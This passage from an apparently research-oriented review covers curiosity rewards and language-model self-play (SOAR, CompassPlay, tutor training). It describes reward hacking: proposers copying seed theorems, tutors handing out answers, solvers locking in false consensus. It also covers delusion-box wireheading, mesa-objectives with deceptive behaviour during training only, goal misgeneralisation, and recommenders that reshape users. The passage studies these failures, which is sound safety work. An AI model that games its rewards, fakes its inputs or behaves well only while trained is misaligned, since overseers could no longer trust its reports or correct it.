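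The comparison of compute is less favourable to SOAR than it looks. A SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, while training one new solver took about 100. Direct training with four times the compute therefore still used only about a quarter of what SOAR needed to find its problems. Training directly for longer would probably not match SOAR's results, though, because the directly trained solvers got worse late in training. On MATH, 128 randomly chosen human-written problems worked better than SOAR's, so people with access to suitable human-written problems would have little reason to use SOAR there.

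The base model had previously failed each of these problems 128 times, but its score of 7.5 shows that it could occasionally solve some of them. Sundaram and colleagues therefore can't rule out that SOAR made rare solutions more common. However, SOAR's lead in percentage points kept growing up to 32 attempts, whereas the models that Chae and colleagues tested lost their lead when given many attempts.

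### Varied problems with wrong answers

To isolate the effect of measuring improvement, Sundaram and colleagues trained three other proposers in the same way but rewarded them with Absolute Zero's formula. These proposers' problems became much less varied. A set of 128 contained an estimated 10.8 distinct kinds of problem, compared with 34.9 for the untrained model and 32.0 and 34.7 for SOAR's proposers on MATH and HARP. One of the three also collapsed, and solvers trained on its problems made little or no progress on any of the datasets.

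The other difficulty-rewarded proposers sometimes wrote very useful problems, so the main advantage of measuring improvement was reliability. Three proposers are too few to show how often collapse happens. Sundaram and colleagues also averaged the difficulty reward over each set of 64, as they did for SOAR, although one strength of a difficulty reward is that it can score every problem separately. But the collapse fits a wider pattern described in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), in which proposers rewarded only for difficulty eventually write artificially complex problems that are useless for learning.

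SOAR has no way to check the proposer's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 32.8% of the answers fully correct for problems that had led to promotions, although about 65% of those problems made mathematical sense. In one SOAR run, the proposer asked for "the value of x" in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), which has no single answer, and gave the answer as 2. The proposers rewarded for difficulty gave correct answers more often (55.5%), but their problems helped less.

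Sundaram and colleagues infer that coherent, varied problems help a stuck solver more than correct answers do. This is plausible because attempting a problem about polynomials can strengthen useful steps even if the official answer is wrong. But the groups of problems differed in several ways. A more direct test would train new solvers on the same problems, some with the original answers and others with corrected ones.

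Surprisingly, SOAR remained stable despite so many wrong answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) removed the data gate from a self-play system for Python tasks, and accuracy fell from 14% before training to below 1% under every reward they tried. With the gate, it rose to about 70%. But they rewarded proposers only for difficulty. SOAR's test on real problems may partly serve as a gate, since a set of useless problems earns no reward and the program discards the solvers trained on it unless there is a promotion.

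### Estimating the gain from two gradients

SOAR needs 16 training runs to score four sets of problems, and it gives every problem in a set the same reward, whether or not the problem is useful. *CompassPlay* (September 2026) introduces a method of the same name that estimates the value of each task without training a solver on it.

The method starts with some reference problems and their solutions, which represent what the solver should get better at. Let L_ref be the solver's error on those solutions, and g_ref the gradient of that error. A proposed task x has a gradient of its own, g(x), for the solver's error on a verified solution to x. A training step of size η on x would change the parameters from θ to θ − ηg(x), so the benefit of the task is

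$$U(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta\, g(x))$$

When a step is small, the change in the error is approximately the gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters:

$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta\, g(x)) \approx L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \eta\, g(x)\cdot g_{\text{ref}}$$

Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$U(x) \approx \eta\, g(x)\cdot g_{\text{ref}}$$

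The dot product is large when training on the task would move the parameters in a direction that also helps with the reference problems. It also grows with the length of g(x), so a proposer could raise it by writing tasks with large gradients that point in a less useful direction. CompassPlay therefore divides by both lengths, which leaves the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$r(x) = \frac{g(x)\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

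Suppose the solver has two parameters, g_ref is (3, 4), and η is 0.01.

| Gradient of the task | Estimated drop in reference error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.05 | 1 |
| (6, 0) | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 |

The second task has the largest estimated benefit, but the first gets the highest reward because it pushes the solver in exactly the right direction. With the cosine, CompassPlay estimates only whether a task pushes the solver in the right direction, and no longer how much the solver will improve. In a test with one run of each version, the cosine led the dot product by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on maths near the end of training, although the dot product had been ahead on maths for most of the run.

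Cowsik and colleagues compared a task's gradient with the learner's own recent movement, whereas CompassPlay compares it with a direction derived from problems someone selected.

### Did it beat the difficulty reward?

The first experiment used Absolute Zero's coding tasks and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The reference was a set of 32 competition maths problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. The solver practised only on code. CompassPlay still filtered tasks by difficulty, and only those that the solver got right in some but not all of eight attempts could earn the cosine reward. The scores below are averages over three coding benchmarks and five maths benchmarks.

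| Training | Runs | Coding | Maths | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| Solver only | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Difficulty reward | 3 | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
| CompassPlay | 3 | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

CompassPlay beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on maths. The maths result is less certain than the coding result because CompassPlay's maths scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across its three runs. CompassPlay also had 32 maths problems with solutions, which the other methods lacked.

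As in Absolute Zero's experiments, training the solver alone produced most of the improvement. On maths, it did slightly better than training with the difficulty reward. CompassPlay's lead over the single solver-only run was 3.4 points on coding and 2.3 on maths, but most of the maths lead came from a benchmark with only 40 problems. On MATH500, the benchmark most like the reference problems, the solver-only run scored 66.1 and CompassPlay 63.3. If CompassPlay's reward had mainly steered the solver towards the reference problems, one would expect its clearest advantage to be on MATH500.

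Calculating the gradients made each step about a third slower. With 69 GPU-hours for each method, CompassPlay's lead over the difficulty reward shrank to 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on maths, and at 40 GPU-hours CompassPlay was behind on both.

*CompassPlay* also includes a comparison with SOAR, using a rebuilt version because no public code was available. The rebuilt version used 109 GPU-hours for 20 rounds and ended with 42.2 on coding and 33.2 on maths, below the untrained model. This shows how much compute it takes to measure improvement by retraining. It is weak evidence about whether SOAR works, because the rebuilt version had only one run, with a tenth as many rounds as the longest original runs and five changes to the method to fit CompassPlay's system.

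### Copying the reference

The second experiment used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The aim was to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. The program showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and asked for a new theorem. This time the reference gradient came from the solver's proof of the seed.

The proposer learned to repeat the seed with different names. A copy has almost the same proof as the original, so the two gradients point in almost the same direction and the reward is close to its maximum. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, sharing over 80% of their distinct symbols with the seed. Under the difficulty reward, the figure had fallen below 1% by round 40. In a separate check at round 39, 77.5% of CompassPlay's theorems were identical to their seeds once the names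 were standardised.

A better estimate of the gain wouldn't have prevented this. Training on a copy does reduce the solver's error on the original proof, even though the solver could already prove that theorem. Sundaram and colleagues had similarly found in early experiments that proposers often copied example problems they could see. SOAR and the coding version of CompassPlay avoid the problem by hiding the reference from the proposer.

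In Lean, the developers instead multiplied the reward by a novelty factor:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x) = r(x)\,\bigl(1 - J(x, x_{\text{seed}})\bigr)$$

J is the number of distinct symbols that the two theorems share, divided by the number that appear in either. If a copy has a cosine of 0.95 and a J of 0.9, its reward falls to 0.095. A more original theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and a J of 0.5 now earns more, 0.2. With this factor, near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 on. The measure can miss copies whose names have changed. At round 40 it flagged 1.5% of theorems, while a stricter test that standardised names first flagged 4.5%.

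After 150 rounds, CompassPlay with the novelty factor had proved 2,031 theorems and the difficulty reward 2,010. CompassPlay had reached 2,010 after 93 rounds, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. The 40% saving and the 21-theorem lead describe the same two curves, and each method had only one run. Averaged over rounds 15 to 115, CompassPlay led the difficulty reward by 13.6 theorems. Novelty alone trailed the difficulty reward by 7.9, so variety alone did not explain the result. The version that copied its seeds still led the difficulty reward by 3.1, perhaps because its solver also kept practising on theorems it had not yet proved.

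### Better at what?

In both systems, the researchers decided what counts as improvement. SOAR measures it on real competition problems, and CompassPlay on 32 maths problems or on proofs of theorems from a fixed list. The proposer can choose the exercises, but it can't freely choose the problems used to value them. Its reward is a change in task performance, or an estimate of one. Schmidhuber's agent, by contrast, earns reward for any improvement in its predictions of whatever it has observed.

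Rewarding measured improvement is therefore close to rewarding learning only through later task results. In both, a proposer gains nothing from exercises that are interesting but irrelevant, which is the main advantage. The main limitation is that someone has to supply suitable problems and a way to check the answers. If a solver improves at something those problems don't cover, the proposer gets no credit.

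The form of the test matters as much as the choice of problems. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained language models as maths tutors and rewarded them for the improvement of a simulated student. If the student's solve rate is p before the lesson and p′ after it, the gain is

$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

so a rise from 0.25 to 0.55 earns 0.4. In an earlier system, the test repeated the problem from the lesson while the student could still see the tutor's words, and the easiest way to get a high score was to tell the student the answer. Macina and colleagues tested the student on a different version of the problem and hid everything the tutor had said. Giving away the answer then no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, and the tutor still did so in 61% of lessons. They had to add a separate penalty to stop it. The student in these experiments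 was a fixed model whose parameters never changed, so the "learning" consisted only of what it had written down during the lesson.

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, show that the method puts few restrictions on what a system can be rewarded for improving. They trained a model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles and rewarded each paraphrase for its effect on a second model that trained on it. They calculated that effect by working backwards through the second model's training. A simpler version, which for a single training step amounts to the dot product of two gradients, failed in their tests because it left out how the usual training algorithm, Adam, rescales each update. CompassPlay's cosine also leaves this out, so its estimates may be less accurate than its derivation would lead one to expect.

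With the full calculation, the target could be almost anything expressible as a differentiable score. When the first model was rewarded for improving predictions of German text, it began to paraphrase English articles in German, although its prompt never mentioned translation. In another experiment, it was rewarded for paraphrases that changed the second model's parameters to form a scannable QR code, and it succeeded. In a smaller version that drew the number 67, the paraphrases still looked like ordinary summaries of Wikipedia.

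## Can an agent collect the reward without learning anything useful?

SOAR and CompassPlay tie the proposer's reward to problems that people selected, but a reward for learning in general is not tied to any such problems. It depends on the difference between two measurements, and an agent can widen that difference without ending up more capable, either by scoring worse on the first one or by finding a new task that it is bad at.

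### Forgetting and relearning

Suppose the robot arm's error at predicting where a block will stop is 0.6, and one step of practice reduces it to 0.2. If the arm keeps what it learned, it earns 0.4 once and nothing afterwards. But suppose the error can also return to 0.6 in one step, perhaps because the arm practises another skill that overwrites the same part of its network. The arm could then alternate forever between learning and forgetting.

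If the designer charges for losses, the arm's rewards are 0.4, −0.4, 0.4 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, they add up to

$$0.4\,(1 - 0.9 + 0.9^2 - \dots) = \frac{0.4}{1 + 0.9} \approx 0.21$$

If only gains count, every second reward is 0 and the total is

$$0.4\,(1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.4}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.1$$

The arm earns about half as much by alternating as by learning once under the first rule, but five times as much under the second. Rewarding absolute learning progress raises the total for alternating to 4, because the arm also earns 0.4 each time it forgets.

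A different discount factor changes these amounts but not the ranking. For any γ between 0 and 1, 0.4/(1 + γ) is less than 0.4 and 0.4/(1 − γ²) is more, so the sign convention decides whether cycling pays. The same holds for more complicated patterns of learning and forgetting. Write e₀ for the error at the start and e₁, e₂ and so on for the errors after each step. When losses count, the total rearranges to

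$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (e_t - e_{t+1}) = e_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} e_t$$

The last term is a weighted average of all later errors. The arm can't change e₀, so it earns the most reward by reducing its error as far and as early as it can and keeping it low.

A designer can adopt the gains-only rule by accident. Suppose the arm is rewarded for its improvement between morning and afternoon, and the arm forgets overnight. The program records a gain of 0.4 each day and never measures the overnight loss. To subtract losses from the reward, the program has to test the arm on skills it isn't currently practising, which is another reason for Schmidhuber's rule of scoring both models on the whole history. SOAR has another protection, since its solver normally returns to a saved copy before each round and the proposer can't gain reward by damaging it.

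Many goal selectors, including MAGELLAN's, nevertheless use absolute progress, which counts losses as well as gains, so the agent returns to skills it is losing. This is fairly safe while the selector only picks the next goal from recent changes. It becomes risky if the agent learns to maximise total absolute progress over a long run and can influence what it forgets. Subtracting losses from the reward removes the incentive to forget skills and relearn them. It also penalises slow learning, whereas Gershman's expected prediction error can reward an agent for keeping its estimates too low.

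### Puzzles that come with their own answers

The rearranged total can't exceed the starting error if the arm is always tested on the same thing, but this limit doesn't apply if the agent can keep adding new material to its record.

Schmidhuber gave a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit whose title, as recorded by The New Atlantis (2009), presented compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, art, science and humour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected in the question session. His own account is in the transcript of a later talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016). He agreed that science helps an agent compress its observations, but said the agent could score much higher with a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The score would rise because data that had looked random would then have a very short description.

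Suppose the device shows the arm 1,000 bits that look like coin tosses, followed by a 128-bit key. Without using the key, the arm's model needs 1,128 bits to store them all. Using the key, it needs only about 178: the key itself, plus a description of about 50 bits recording that the first 1,000 bits are all ones encrypted with that key. The reward is the difference, about 950. The device then repeats this with a new key, and the arm earns about 950 every time.

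Penalizing losses doesn't help here, because the reward compares the old and new models on the same record. The arm receives no penalty when the 1,000 puzzling bits arrive and a reward when the key explains them. If a designer also penalized the arrival of the bits, the arm would lose 178 bits per round by using the device. But this would bring back the mistake Schmidhuber's rule was meant to avoid, since an agent penalized for every new observation does best by observing as little as possible.

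The trick works because real agents don't have enough computing power to try all 2¹²⁸ keys. A compressor with unlimited time could try them all, find the short description by itself, and gain nothing when the device revealed the answer.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* gives a fuller version of the objection. Schmidhuber considered some possible behaviours, found that art and science scored highest, and approved of both. A capable agent would search a larger set that also contains the encryption device, which scores higher and has almost no value to anyone. Both accounts come from Yudkowsky's side, and Arbital describes the proposal as a complete and moral goal for an AI, which goes further than Schmidhuber's written argument that curiosity helps with later goals. The objection is strongest against an agent that has no other reward.

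Schmidhuber's 2008 paper contains part of a possible answer. He argues that compressing the past is useful because short explanations usually capture a regularity that also helps predict the future. General relativity, for instance, produced compression progress by explaining observations that deviated from Newton's predictions, and physicists could keep using it. An old key, however, is useless for the next stream. A designer could therefore reward only improvements that carry over to new data. This would defeat the simplest device, but not one that revealed each key halfway through a stream, because the key would then help predict the second half.

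In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask how an agent can tell in advance where it will make progress. They represent a record with a curve that shows the length of its shortest description for each amount of computing time. A drop is a breakthrough. For an encrypted stream, the curve stays flat until there is enough time to search for the key, and then falls steeply. Once the device reveals the key, the curve drops after very little computing time.

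In their analysis, a recent breakthrough is the best sign that more progress is coming. They measure the time since the last breakthrough in bits of model complexity. Under two of their three assumptions about the world, each further bit without progress roughly halves the chance of another breakthrough. The size of past breakthroughs hardly matters. Simulations with three simple kinds of program supported these trends.

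A better forecast doesn't solve Yudkowsky's problem, however, because the device will in fact produce more compression progress. An agent that returns to the source of its latest breakthrough would return to the device. Herrmann and Schmidhuber even reserve their strongest sense of "interesting" for an observation that allows a shorter description of what the agent already knows, as a revealed key does. They discuss using language models to judge what people would find worth learning, which would probably rule the device out. But they doubt that human judgement is a good long-term guide for a machine that knows different things and learns differently.

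Arbital warns against simply banning the device, because the arm's next-best option may be much the same. If the designer forbids ciphers, the arm could have a machine deal cards in an order computed from a hidden number, then reveal the number. Arbital prefers to give agents limited tasks and restrict them to kinds of behaviour already known to be acceptable. The case also supports measuring improvement on problems that the agent cannot write, as SOAR does, although this means giving up a reward for learning in general.

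### Agents that can falsify their inputs

The encryption device at least sends the arm real observations. In 2011, Ring and Orseau compared four idealised agents that could fake their observations using a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent sends the box a small program that can replace what the agent is about to observe. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which agents would start to use it.

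1. The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of each observation. It programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step.
2. The goal-seeking agent checks its observations to see whether it has reached its goal. It programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that passes the check.
3. The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something predictable.
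4. The knowledge-seeking agent starts with every environment it considers possible and earns more as its observations rule them out. It avoids constant use of the box.

The agents don't need to be certain that the box works. Ring and Orseau show that the first agent will be using it by the time its estimate of the probability that the box exists passes

$$\frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. An agent that expects 0.5 would switch by the time it was two thirds sure.

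An agent that sets its own goals can collect the reward by faking the evidence of success. If a robot arm uses a camera image to judge whether it has stacked a red block on a blue one, showing the camera a picture of the stack earns the same reward as building it and takes less time. A self-set goal therefore needs a test that the agent can't fool.

The fourth agent resists the box because it wrote the box's program. It would see the same fake observations in every environment that contains such a box, so seeing them rules none of these environments out. Ring and Orseau concluded that an agent of this kind might be the best basis for general AI. In the same year, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) set out a formal theory of an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its whole world.

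This is good evidence that a reward for knowledge is harder to fake than a reward for success or accurate prediction, but only for agents that no one could build. All four agents reason over every computable environment, which no real computer can do. Ring and Orseau also call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" instead of theorems. The knowledge doesn't have to be useful, either. The fourth agent prefers the observations it finds hardest to predict, so it could spend its time watching a noisy television.

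Practical curious agents are also less well protected. They usually have one network that chooses actions and another that makes predictions, and the prediction network doesn't automatically receive the action network's output. The action network could therefore program the box to show a pattern that the prediction network hasn't yet learned, wait for the prediction error to fall, and move on to another pattern. The agent would be rewarded for learning progress while observing only patterns it had produced itself.

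In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard suggests a remedy in which the agent computes its score from its model of the world, not directly from its observations. An arm that knew it had replaced the camera image would infer that the blocks were still on the table, and would score itself accordingly. This requires an accurate model. Hibbard replies that an agent without one has simpler problems, since it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

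### When a model marks its own answers

These problems arise in working systems that use self-play with language models, because one model writes the exercises and in some versions also determines what counts as a good answer. Pu and colleagues tested which part of such a system prevents it from collecting reward without learning anything useful. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, to write short Python programs and predict what they print. The reward for the proposer, which writes the programs, was 1 minus the accuracy of the solver, which predicts the output, over eight attempts. They then varied three things in this setup.

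The first difference between runs was the solver's reward. In some runs, the solver received a reward of 1 for matching Python's output. In others, it had no access to the true output and was rewarded for agreeing with itself. It answered each question 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the 16 that matched it. The second difference was the reference answer for the proposer's reward, which was either Python's output or the answer the proposer claimed. The third was whether the runs used a data gate like Absolute Zero's, which kept out programs that crashed or gave different outputs when run twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format could enter the training pool.

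They ran seven of the eight possible combinations and repeated them in a much simpler language. The table shows accuracy after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the simpler language.

| Gate | Standard for the proposer | Solver's reward | Python | Simpler language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | Correctness | 0.71 | 0.61 |
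| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | Correctness | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Correctness | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the gate made far more difference than either reward. With the gate, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well as one rewarded for being right. The gated runs also improved at working out a program's input from its output and at writing code, while the ungated runs collapsed on both tasks.

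Agreement fails as a reward because it reinforces whichever answer is already most common, correct or not. If 10 of the 16 answers are A and 6 are B, each A earns 0.625 and each B earns 0.375, so training makes A more likely. Eventually all 16 answers match and each earns 1. No answer then does better than any other, so the solver has nothing more to learn from the task. In the two ungated runs with this reward, agreement was nearly complete and accuracy was close to zero within about 200 training steps.

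Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on false answers, it earned more reward from corrupted tasks than from clean ones, because agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. For example, if a program prints a set of words in an order that can change from run to run, following the code doesn't lead to a single answer, so the solver can settle on any habitual answer. But if the program adds up the squares of the odd numbers in a list, attempts that follow the code keep arriving at the correct total, which competes with any false consensus.

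The solvers rewarded for correctness failed in another way. Without the gate, the proposer produced programs whose output depended on random ordering, how Python displays decimals, or side effects. The recorded output was only one of several the program could produce, so the solver learned very little even when its answers were checked against it.

The simpler language separates these two failures. It has 15 operators, such as addition and taking the larger of two numbers. Every valid expression gives exactly one whole number, so it can't be ambiguous, and the language itself prevents much of what the gate would otherwise filter out. As a result, solvers rewarded for correctness stayed close to their starting score without the gate, although they didn't clearly improve. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse. Ambiguous outputs therefore make false agreement easier, but it can happen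 without them.

Pu and colleagues also report that, without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the true output. They think this proposer wrote cleaner programs, so the solver could reach a false consensus more quickly. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The finding is much less certain than the effect of the gate, because it comes from comparing two runs that both ended near zero.

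Further runs with the agreement reward tested how strict the gate has to be by letting each invalid task through with a fixed probability. At 5%, the solver's agreement was already well above its accuracy on the training tasks, but its test accuracy barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, the score on a broader test that included other kinds of problem was slightly above its starting level, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the collapse.

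Loosening the gate later in training didn't help either. When the researchers trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then let through 5% of invalid tasks, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. Letting through 5% from the start had done little damage, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

These experiments support strictly checking that each exercise has a definite answer before giving any reward, but they don't show that such a check is enough to make self-play productive. Late in training with a strict check, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool and learning stalled. This kind of check also can't detect a pointless exercise. CompassPlay's copied theorems were valid, and a program that encrypts a row of ones with a fixed key would pass such a check because it gives the same output every time.

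### A tutor that gives away the answer

A gain on a test may not come from learning, even if the question is valid and its answer is correct. Macina and colleagues concluded from their work with maths tutors that rewarding a student's improvement favours teaching over telling the student the answer only under three conditions.

The test must use a different problem from the lesson, the student must take it without seeing the tutor's words, and the tutor must be penalized for giving away the solution. To apply this penalty, Macina and colleagues have another language model read each lesson. If the tutor has made a false statement or given away the solution, it gets a fixed penalty instead of any reward for the student's improvement.

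The tutor can't increase its reward by making the student worse first, because the program compares the student's 16 attempts at the test problem before the lesson with 16 attempts afterwards. The student's parameters also never change, so damage from one lesson can't carry over into the next, as it could with the arm measured each morning.

Macina and colleagues removed the conditions one at a time from the training of a four-billion-parameter tutor to find out what each contributed. They also used a separate model that scores teaching quality to compare the tutors' replies with those of human teachers in recorded maths lessons.

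| Training | Student's gain | Lessons in which the tutor gave the solution | Replies preferred to the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the penalty | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without a different test problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The tutors were trained to raise the student's gain, but the gain is almost the same in every row, so it couldn't be used to tell good teaching from bad. Macina and colleagues found that the student improved by about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it. The student's own written attempts probably accounted for much of the gain, since other tutors that gave away the solution in more than 80% of lessons still achieved gains of 0.13 or 0.14.

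This explains why a better test alone didn't stop the tutors from giving away solutions. Language models start with a strong tendency to answer questions, and one of the untrained models gave the solution in 98% of lessons. Without a penalty, nothing in training discouraged this. The apparent exception, the 13% in the last row, is unreliable because 40% of that tutor's lessons were cut off before they finished.

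The results support using all three conditions together, but each row comes from a single training run of one small model. Even with the full method, the tutor gave away the solution in nearly a third of lessons. A fixed language model is also a poor substitute for a child, who gets tired, forgets and has different misconceptions.

After training, the 27-billion-parameter version of the tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, although the reward did not specify this. It also stopped asking them to work independently. Independent work helps a student over a series of problems, but each of these lessons ended with a test on a single problem. To reward a tutor for gradually withdrawing its help, the designer would have to test the student after several lessons.

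## Do self-directed agents end up pursuing something their designers did not choose?

A tutor that gives away answers is still doing what its reward favours, but an agent's objective can also change. Training may give the agent a goal that only happened to match the reward, or the agent may rewrite the code that sets its goals.

### An objective inside the learner

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how the first of these could happen. A training algorithm searches for network parameters that earn a high reward. The network it finds might itself carry out a search, for instance by comparing plans and picking the one that scores best on some internal measure. The paper calls the training algorithm's measure the base objective and the network's own measure the mesa-objective. Designers write only the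 base objective, and training keeps whatever mesa-objective led to high reward.

In one example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in every training maze, so the reward doesn't determine which of the two goals the agent learns. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and red boxes, it may skilfully find its way to a box. This differs from reward hacking, because the reward formula is correct and the agent now scores badly on it.

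Hubinger and colleagues consider meta-learning the existing research closest to producing such learners. The networks trained by Duan, Wang and their colleagues kept learning new tasks after their weights were frozen. Suppose an outer loop trains the robot arm on many pairs of blocks in which the heavier block always belongs at the bottom. The arm may acquire a procedure for finding the heavier block and building on it. Given a pair in which the lighter block belongs at the bottom, the arm would still learn the blocks' weights by lifting them, but it would use what it learned to pursue the wrong goal and build the stack upside down.

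Learning within a task doesn't prove that a network has an objective. A network can follow the stay-or-switch rule for the two-lever bandit without searching for anything. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, so behaviour alone can't show whether a network is one. They write that the conditions that produce mesa-objectives (the objectives of learned optimisers) are very poorly understood.

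"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) describes a learner that behaves well only while it is being trained. It would have to care about results beyond its next update, understand that training could change its goal, and expect training to end. Good behaviour in tests would then reveal little about its goal. The paper calls its analysis of when this would happen speculative.

### Agents that run past the coin

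Experiments have confirmed the simpler part of the argument, that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was elsewhere, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but often missed the coin.

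An agent can score fairly well while pursuing a goal its designers did not choose. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a simple baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than pursuit of the coin.

More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent pursue them wherever they appeared in the level.

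These results are good evidence that agents can behave as if they had a goal nobody chose, but weak evidence for mesa-objectives, because a habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour without any internal search. The agents also didn't set their own goals. The problem can affect any trained agent, but one that learns its own tests of success can also learn the wrong tests.

### An incentive that an outer loop exposes

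Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that adding an outer loop can change what a system effectively pursues, even if the reward stays the same. They start with a news service that scores its recommender on how well it predicts readers' clicks. The recommender can improve its score by learning what readers like, or by changing the readers, for instance by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

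They built a game to find out what reveals such an incentive. In the game, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and the one before it.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The researchers wanted an agent that considered only the present reward, so they set its discount factor to 0. Defecting is therefore the intended behaviour, despite its name, and cooperating represents changing future conditions to one's own advantage.

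The outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts the learning rates. Each learner's score was only its reward on the last of those T steps, so the outer loop didn't explicitly add up future rewards either.

The agents almost never learned to cooperate without the outer loop, but often did with it, especially in large populations with short intervals. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

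The table shows why. The inner loop compares rewards within a row, where the previous choice is the same, and defecting earns 0.5 more in both rows. The outer loop compares whole learners, whose earlier choices affect their later rewards. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 at every step, while one that always defects earns −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. A cooperator that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and −0.5 at every step after that. A larger population is more likely to include a persistent cooperator, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

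Two further experiments separated possible causes. One replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1, which shows that a longer time horizon is sufficient. The other used Q-learning, a standard method for estimating each action's value, with no outer loop and a discount factor of 0. In 10 of 30 runs the agent mostly cooperated, because an agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation coincides with higher rewards. This happened only when the researchers gave the agent a particular starting experience. Meta-learning is therefore not the only way to expose a hidden incentive.

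A prediction test gave similar results. The system had to predict two random numbers that each averaged 0, so the best prediction was 0 for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other at the next step. This added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and made the next prediction easier. Systems trained in the ordinary way passed the test by avoiding this trick, but those trained with population-based training and large populations often failed.

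Krueger and colleagues then simulated the news service, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers returned more often when the top article interested them. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time to predict clicks, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. Over 20 trials, the outer loop made accuracy rise faster. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. At the same level of accuracy, the outer loop changed readers more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

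The simulation exaggerates how easily a recommender can change people, and the researchers built those changes into it. They found the same pattern only when the mix of readers changed faster than individual readers' interests. Population-based training copies parameters directly, which gives the outer loop more control than it has in most meta-learning methods. Still, the experiments show that changing the learning algorithm can change a system's behaviour even when the reward formula stays the same. The risk is greatest when an outer loop scores a system on data that the system can influence.

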